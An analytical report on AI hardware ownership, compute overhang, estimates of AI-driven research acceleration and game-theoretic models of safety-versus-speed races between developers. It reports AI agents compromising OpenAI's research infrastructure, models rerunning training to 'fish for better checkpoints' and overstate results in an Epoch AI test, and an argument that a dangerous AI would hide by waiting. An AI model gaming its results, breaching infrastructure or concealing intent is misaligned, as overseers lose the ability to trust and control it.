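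Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance, because this hides which abilities the followers have matched. The followers have done well at coding, which earns the leaders most of their money. SemiAnalysis judged in August 2026 that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rise in revenue, which was not true of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

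A lag of four to eight months is short compared with the years the first five developers had in the earlier worked example. But it is an average for models whose makers could study the leaders' products, and nobody has tested how long followers would take if the leaders kept a system secret. People without a data centre are also not far behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

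### Who owns the hardware and who uses it

Chip companies do not publish how many chips each customer owns, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. It divides each chip maker's reported revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, then assigns the chips to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many operations per second. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The count includes chips not yet installed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes chips smuggled into China.

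Ownership of AI compute is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* attributes three quarters of that to chips Google designed itself.

The best breakdown by country is older. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 large systems. In March 2025, the United States had 75% of their total performance and China had 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners may be more secretive than others. The country shares are also based on where the machines are located, and a company can rent machines in another country.

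Later evidence suggests that China is still far behind in hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Under American export controls, Huawei also struggles to obtain the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory supply as Huawei in 2026.

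OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, mainly from the companies that own most of the world's supply. Google and Meta own much more than their AI labs use, because they also need chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents many to outside customers. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of the hardware each lab had for research, training and serving users in December 2025. The last column compares each lab's central estimate with the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then running worldwide.

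| Lab | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% interval | Share of running AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

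OpenAI's figure is the most reliable among labs that rent their hardware. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI rented the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a very similar number, 1.64 million.

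Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using chips from Amazon and Google. For the labs inside Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its hardware.

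### How much hardware is spare

Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 12 to 16 million of these were in use, if installation takes three to six months. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so 30 to 40 million may now be in use.

A single training run uses very little of this hardware. At 35% utilisation, all the AI hardware running at the end of 2025 could have completed Grok 4's training in about a day. Spread over three months, the run would have needed between 1% and 2% of that hardware. If the largest run has since grown fivefold a year, it now needs about 5%. These figures limit how much overhang there can be, in the sense of room to scale up the largest run quickly. A developer that took over every AI chip in the world for three months could make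 its largest run roughly 20 to 80 times bigger. In practice it could do much less, because the chips are in hundreds of places and training works best when they have fast connections to each other.

Serving users takes more hardware. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If the other four labs did the same, their services together ran on about 3 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth to a quarter of the hardware in use. This estimate is probably slightly too high, since Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training.

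More than half of the world's running AI hardware was probably outside the five labs. Some of it ran open-weight models or smaller companies' models. Some was used to generate images and video, or for biology and robotics. A large part ran programs, similar in design to language models, that select what people see on Instagram and in Google's advertisements. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these main uses takes up the most of the large owners' hardware, and its estimates of chip sales do not show how many chips are idle at any moment.

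All of this hardware could run powerful AI if its owners thought that was worth more than its current use. Epoch AI has estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents (AI systems that work through a task over many steps) at once if each used a leading model, or billions if they used efficient open-weight models. So if an AI as capable as a skilled worker needed no more compute than today's models, the world would have a large overhang in AI Impacts' sense, meaning enough spare or divertible hardware to run many copies of that AI.

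Hardware built for other purposes adds less computing power than one might expect from the number of chips. Newman notes that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs from its count. If 300 million of them still work and the average one does a fiftieth as much computation as an H100, they would add 6 million H100-equivalents, under a fifth of the AI hardware now running. The 300 million and the fiftieth are both guesses. These GPUs also have little memory and sit in private homes with slow connections. They could run small models, as many already do, but would be almost useless for a large training run.

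### From overhang to shortage

Newman argues that over the past four years AI has used up an overhang, by which he means resources that already existed for AI to draw on, not just idle machines. When ChatGPT came out, the chip industry was already enormous and could switch its factories to new designs. Vast amounts of text were available to train on, and most office work already happened on computers, where AI could take it over. AI developers could not have grown as fast if they had needed to build all of this first. Newman estimates that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

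That figure is probably too high. He also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would produce only about a 170-fold increase by May 2026, though that is still very large growth. Counting only chips sold since 2022 would give a larger number, because the total would start near zero.

Newman thinks a shortage has now replaced the overhang. Agents can work for hours on one request, and a programmer can run many of them, so demand has outgrown supply. Anthropic and others have tightened usage limits. The cost of renting an H100, a four-year-old design, fell for years and then began to rise. There is also less production left to divert from other uses. He cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

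Other evidence supports him on prices and demand. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, finds that demand for the text AI models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If many owners had idle hardware, they would be renting it out, and prices would not have risen this much.

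OpenAI and Anthropic, which Epoch AI considers the most likely causes of the tight supply, used only 15–20% of the world's running AI hardware at the end of 2025. A shortage at today's prices means that the rest is busy, but a richer buyer could still outbid the present users. The shortage therefore doesn't rule out an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, which does not require idle machines. If someone discovered tomorrow how to build an AI that ran on existing chips and could do most jobs, it would earn far more than a program that recommends videos, and owners would switch to it.

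The shortage does change who could take advantage of such a discovery. When prices are high and owners have promised their capacity to large customers under long contracts, a newcomer may be unable to rent enough for a large training run, even if it could afford last year's price. So there are probably fewer able developers in 2026 than one would estimate by counting chips.

The leading labs also have less and less of other users' hardware left to take over. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Epoch AI calculates that their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Newman's shortage is therefore better evidence about the next few years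 than about how much hardware a sudden discovery could use today.

### A surplus that only later software revealed

All these figures describe what hardware can do with today's software. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke looked at chess, where software has become much better. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke asked how old and slow a computer could be and still play that well with a modern program.

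In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke used Stockfish 8, which had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions on modern hardware. (Kasparov's rating in 1997 was a little over 2,800.) When he cut its compute to that of a 300 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary personal computer of 1997, the program still played at about 3,000. He estimated that it would drop to Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a personal computer available in 1994, so the supercomputer had been unnecessary. Hippke puts the surplus at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000.

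Nobody in 1994 could have found this surplus by counting computers. People were using the 486 machines for spreadsheets, and anyone surveying chess hardware would have concluded that only a company like IBM had close to enough.

Hippke guesses that future algorithms will also get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware. Chess is weak evidence for a number that large, because it is a narrow game with fixed rules and programmers had decades to refine their methods. Hippke also found that chess programs built on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones.

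GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in March 2023. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with less than a third of GPT-4's training compute. The hardware to train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 therefore existed before GPT-4 was released, but developers lacked the method and the data. Some of that data may have come from larger models that did not exist in 2023, so a description of Kimi K2.5's algorithms alone might not have been enough to build it then.

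A hidden surplus would also make any count of able developers too low. Suppose powerful AI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods. At 35% utilisation, a developer would need about 3.3 million H100s for 100 days, more than any lab had at the end of 2025. If a new method cut the requirement a hundredfold, about 33,000 H100s would be enough. Huawei's Horinger site has more than twice that capacity. Renting the 33,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $160 million, and MiniMax, which is not considered a leading lab, spent almost that much on research compute in a year.

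## Whether the first developer would pull ahead before others arrive

If a method let companies like MiniMax build powerful AI, the first developer to find it would have far more hardware than one system needs. That developer could run many copies and set them to work on a better system while its rivals were still learning how to build the original.

Followers can catch up more easily if an advanced AI takes little compute to train. The first developer benefits if the AI takes little compute to run, since its machines can then run more copies. But those copies lengthen its lead only if they speed up its research and rivals can't quickly reproduce or steal the method.

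### A few can build before many can

In a comment on Bergal's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected to the idea that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build it safely. He argued that a couple of people will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of them probably will. He expected things to get a lot better or a lot worse very quickly once one AGI exists, so the world would rarely reach the stage where thousands of people can build one.

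He allowed two exceptions. One is a huge hardware overhang combined with poor secrecy about how to build AGI, so that the period when only a few developers can build it ends as soon as the method gets out. The other is a ban on AGI research that holds for some time, while chips keep improving, and then fails.

The objection assumes that people who can build AGI will do so. Another commenter suggested that each actor able to build an unaligned AGI (one that doesn't share its makers' goals) might have only a 1% chance of doing so, because of laws or because people understood the danger. On average, about 100 actors would then need the ability before one of them built it. Kokotajlo doubted that arguments alone could make people so cautious. A serious accident might, but he didn't expect one in time, because an AI clever enough to do serious damage would probably also realize that it was better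 off waiting.

The leading labs' behaviour since then supports him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and says the company does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself. About five leading developers are trying to build more powerful systems, so 1% looks far too low.

His claim that the first AGI would change everything quickly is less secure. One commenter imagined a single giant system that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly worse ones at $100 million each, and a million even worse ones at $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, and the commenter thought the many lesser systems would together be more powerful than the best one. But the commenter conceded that this would not hold if running the best system were cheap compared with developing it. Its owner could then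 deploy many copies, and it would matter a great deal whether the owner sold access to them or kept them private.

### From one training run to many copies

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP over 100 days. Its machines would need to perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which would require about 330,000 H100s at 35% utilisation.

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If this one has a trillion parameters and produces 50 tokens a second, each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second (2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 50). At 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. If a human-level system needed ten times as much computation per copy, the cluster could run only 120,000.

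The calculation ignores memory, which often limits the number of copies before processing speed does. In training, a model processes long stretches of text in parallel, but a running copy produces one token at a time and has to keep a record in memory of everything it has read and written so far. Copies on the same group of chips can share one set of parameters, but each normally needs its own record.

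An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 32 has 2,560. If each parameter takes one byte, the model fills 1,000 gigabytes and leaves 1,560 for the records. An agent on a very long task might need 100 gigabytes for its records, so the group could run only 15 copies, although it has enough processing power for 112. The whole cluster could then run about 150,000 copies. Each copy would also slow to about 40 tokens a second, because the chips must read the parameters and records from memory for every token. Developers can compress the records, and at 14 gigabytes or less per copy, the cluster would have room for the original million or so copies.

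If the developer used half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would have half as many copies for its own use. Research experiments also need compute, and in the table they get half of the remaining hardware.

| Assumption added | Copies available for research |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic is the only limit | 1.2 million |
| Each copy needs 100 gigabytes for its record | 150,000 |
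| Half the machines serve customers | 75,000 |
| Half of the rest run experiments | about 40,000 |

The developer could run more copies by turning customers away, but it would lose the income that pays for the hardware. It could also outbid other users for more machines, since the 330,000 H100s are only about 1% of the AI hardware now in use. Existing contracts would slow this down.

Forty thousand copies would still be a large research staff. They could work around the clock, each generating 40 tokens a second, which is about 30 words, or 12 times the speed of ordinary speech.

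### Self-improvement on fixed hardware

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, estimates what such a staff could achieve without new hardware. It starts from an AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. At a company with 1,000 researchers, the 40,000 copies above would supply about half that much labour, if talking speed is a fair guide to thinking speed.

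Progress grows more slowly than research labour. In Forethought's simple economic model, 30 times as many researchers make software improve 2.8 times as fast (30<sup>0.3</sup>), because people working in parallel get in one another's way. Making each researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by a further 5.5 (30<sup>0.5</sup>), for a 15-fold speed-up overall. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

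Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on a parameter called r. It is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. Here, "doubling" means being able to run twice as many copies on the same hardware, or an equally useful gain in ability. Each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

The other parameter, p, measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research, and its median is 0.3. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The reduction is 3% at Forethought's median r of 1.2 and 11% at an r of 2.4. If r is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling would take about 11 days. Forethought also lowers r as software approaches its limits,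 which it puts between 6 and 16 factors of ten away.

Forethought ran the model many times with different values and estimated a probability of about 60% that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in under a year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten years' worth. The probabilities of the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%.

These results depend heavily on r, and the evidence for its value is weak. Forethought began with a measured value of 1.4 for programs that recognise images. It raised this to 4 to account for better capabilities and later improvements to trained models, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because the hardware would stay fixed and good ideas would become harder to find. It used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to allow either a steady slowdown or rapid acceleration.

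Forethought also assumes that nobody stops the process to check that it is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. A developer that paused for that long would miss more than one doubling at Forethought's median speed. But the assumption that hardware stays fixed is conservative, since a leading lab would probably keep buying chips.

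### Whether experiments would hold the copies back

Much AI research consists of testing ideas, which takes compute. However many copies of its AI a developer runs, they may end up waiting for experiments to finish. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find, and progress slows.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

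Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, and L is research labour. The share α sets the relative importance of compute and labour, and Forethought uses 0.5. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero and K is fixed at 1, progress has a maximum speed of α<sup>1/ρ</sup>, because L<sup>ρ</sup> approaches zero as L grows without limit. With ρ at −0.2, this maximum is 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32 times today's speed.

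The table shows this maximum for several values of ρ, and the speed the formula gives for 900 times as much labour.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up | Speed-up with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | none | 30 |

Epoch AI, which made the objection, cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

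Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Its best argument is that experiments are the scarce input, and better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same machines. Sceptics can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those a lab can run. But algorithms have kept improving over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute.

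The economic estimates also fit AI research poorly in other ways. They come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and Forethought has to extrapolate them to changes of a thousandfold or more. They measure the effect of adding workers, so they are weak evidence about the effect of making workers cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

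In the table, lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 cuts the speed-up from 30 to 10 at 900 times the labour, which matters a good deal to a developer whose lead is only a few months. This seems to conflict with Forethought's claim that the change would make little difference until labour had grown far more than a thousandfold. Forethought's overall estimate is cautious, however, giving a 10–40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

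Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. For example, a lab could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. This would measure ρ more directly than using data from factories.

### How much AI research AI can do in 2026

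The best evidence of a speed-up in AI development comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

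The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Part of the gap may come from how each company's models perform on benchmarks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the view that experiments already limit the pace of research.

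OpenAI's agents are also doing more of the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from the company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' ability may have risen less than these shares did.

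The success rate also varied with the type of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents do only some parts of research well, people end up spending most of their time on the other parts, which then limit how fast the research goes. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that people still chose the research priorities.

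OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. If ρ is close to zero, losing that much compute would slow research by about 16% and losing that many people would slow it by about 23%, which implies that agents make research only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The question was hypothetical, but the implied speedup is well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

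OpenAI's experience suggests that compute is scarce. In August, security restrictions cut the GPUs available for work on its Astra model by 59% in a week. OpenAI found that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. The company expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Agents do much worse when they have to complete a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to improve a trained model. Epoch AI compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training.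 Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lab using such agents would have to check their work carefully, which would reduce the benefit of having thousands of them. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better, but still did not match it.

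This test covered only one problem, with a budget of about $6,000 per model at $2 an hour. The human method was a published success, so an average human attempt might also have fallen short. But the test measures whether an AI can find and develop a new idea by itself, which success rates on short tasks don't. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion from two case studies. For now, the copies would be much more like a large staff of fast assistants than like the researchers in Forethought's model.

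### The lead and the time rivals need

When AI speeds up research, the leader does not necessarily get more months ahead of its rivals. Suppose rivals follow the same path as the leader four months later, which was the average lag of the best open-weight models early in 2026. AI then speeds up their research four months after it speeds up the leader's, so they remain four months behind. The gap in capability still grows, because the leader gets more done in those four months.

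If progress runs at twice the earlier pace, as METR estimates, the leader would make eight months of progress in four months. Forethought's median estimate is that software would improve eight times as fast. Software accounts for only half of recent progress and hardware is fixed, so overall progress would be four times as fast, and the leader would be 16 months of progress ahead. Forethought also gives a 40% chance of at least three years of progress within four months, which would create a gap about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A gap that large might leave one developer dominant, an outcome Nick Bostrom weighed against one in which developers are more evenly matched.

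The lag could also grow if the leader kept its best model to itself, because rivals can now study the leaders' products, train on their answers and use their models for research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a newer model helps with research. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one well-defined task, but a developer whose rivals had only the older model would have a real advantage on work of this kind.

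Leading labs already treat information about their research as valuable to competitors. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Secrecy matters most when the overhang is large. A rival with 33,000 H100s, a tenth of the leader's cluster in the example, would need 1,000 days for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the new method needed a hundredth as much compute, the rival could finish in 10 days. The time rivals need for training normally protects a leader, but in this case the lead would end soon after they learned the method. This is Kokotajlo's first exception, and it applies to anyone who can get a few tens of thousands of chips.

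A thief who stole the finished model would not need to train it, and might steal it before the leader had gained much from running copies of it. The theft would immediately erase the lead in capability, but the leader could build a new lead. A thief with a tenth of the leader's hardware could run only a tenth as many copies and experiments. In Forethought's model, with its median values, the thief's software would then improve about a quarter as fast as the leader's (10<sup>−0.6</sup>), unless the thief could steal the next model too. A thief with as much hardware as the leader could keep up.

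## Why more developers can make a race more dangerous, and what concentration costs

When several developers are nearly tied, each may have to choose between finishing its safety work and finishing first. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice since 2013. In most of them, adding competitors increases the danger, but the size of the effect depends on how strong the newcomers are and what the competitors know about one another. Having fewer developers also has drawbacks, such as concentrated power, which the models mostly leave out.

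### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

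A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that gain rarely makes up for a difference in capability. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team possible, taking no precautions, beats the most capable team possible taking all of them.

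Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper considers this close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to develop. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

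If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε. This changes the winner only if the team's capability is less than ε below its best rival's. Since the team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, the chance of this is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. When it happens, the team gets s, its own chance of success, instead of s(1 − e), the value to it of a rival's equally likely success. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/µ.

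The cost arises when the team would have won anyway. This has probability 1/n, and the team's chance of success is then lower by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while its gain from reducing safety stays the same.

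If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, strong teams can be more cautious than weak ones. A team's safety is then x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

If everyone knows every capability, only the leader's advantage over the next team, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be less than s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, or complete safety if its advantage is larger than e.

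The table gives the probability of disaster at µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In every row of the table, the risk is higher with five teams than with two, and knowledge also raises it. In the row where the risk with two teams is zero, adding a third team would raise it to 0.33.

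More teams do not always raise the risk, however. When teams know only their own capabilities, with e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. A team cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5 in a race between two, or below 3 in a race between five. The winner of the larger race cuts corners more often (24% of the time, against 14%), but when it does, its capability is usually close to the threshold because it is the best of five, so it cuts only a little. This exception is narrow, since at the same settings the risk is 12.5% with seven teams and 34% with ten.

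### An overhang in the race model

The model does not include hardware, so applying it to an overhang takes some interpretation. Most simply, an overhang increases n. In the earlier worked example, it raised the number of organisations that could use a discovery at once from five to fifty. With µ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, that increase would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to 96%.

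That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the model gives all fifty teams the same prospects, whereas the forty-five newcomers in the example have smaller budgets than the original five. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the top two teams affect the result, so adding teams weaker than the second changes nothing. Newcomers make the race more dangerous only if some of them have a real chance of winning. A large overhang could give them that chance, because training would take so little compute that a big budget would no longer be much of an advantage.

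An overhang could also widen the gap between the top two teams, because the first developer might use its spare hardware to run thousands of AI researchers. In the model, the average gap is µ/(n + 1). At µ = 2 this is 0.67 with two teams, 0.33 with five and 0.04 with fifty, so a crowded race usually leaves the leader little room for caution. The model cannot represent a growing lead, because it fixes each team's capability from the start. A leader that expected to pull away would be under most pressure at the beginning, before its AI researchers had done much work.

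An overhang could raise or lower µ. If a rival needs only ten days to train a system once it learns the method, a leader that spends a month on safety tests can lose first place. Precautions then affect who wins more than differences in capability do, which corresponds to a low µ. If the method is hard to copy, the team that has it may be far ahead whatever precautions it takes, and µ is high. In the model, an overhang therefore looks most dangerous when the method leaks early, because many teams can then use it and none has much of a lead.

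### What later models change

In the original model, a team with even a tiny advantage always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two competitors, the probability that competitor 1 wins is:

exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A competitor with a score 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches the original model.

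More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the winner. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for competitors to know one another's capabilities. They may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. A 2022 draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives an example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, in which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each developer knowing only its own if decisiveness, m, is above about 6, and safer if m is lower. It is at least as safe as either if developers don't know even their own capabilities, but a developer can hardly choose not to know its own.

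The draft suggests that a race is less decisive when researchers don't know which algorithms will work than when progress comes from scaling up known ones. An overhang might therefore produce the first kind of race and then the second. While everyone is looking for the missing method, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. Once the method leaks, competitors know what to build and already have the hardware, so a few weeks can decide who wins.

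Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When overall safety depends partly on the losers, weaker competitors have a reason to take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose. But competitors are also tempted to skimp on precautions, since each gets less of the benefit from its own precautions and can rely on the others' efforts. The temptation to skimp is stronger, so the risk rises as safety depends more on the losers. Weak newcomers therefore matter more than in the original model, since forty-five losing developers could still release forty-five dangerous systems. But the draft models only two competitors, so it gives no estimate for fifty. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

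Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

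Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the critical number. If there are fewer firms than that, the extra resources can support enough safety work to reduce the risk, but if there are more, they increase it. Cheaper compute gives each firm more to spend and also lets new firms in, so it could make the race safer at first and more dangerous once enough of them have joined.

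### Putting numbers on the pressure to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. If they go slowly, they know more about safety by the time they build the most dangerous systems, but they spend longer exposed to the danger of the systems they already have.

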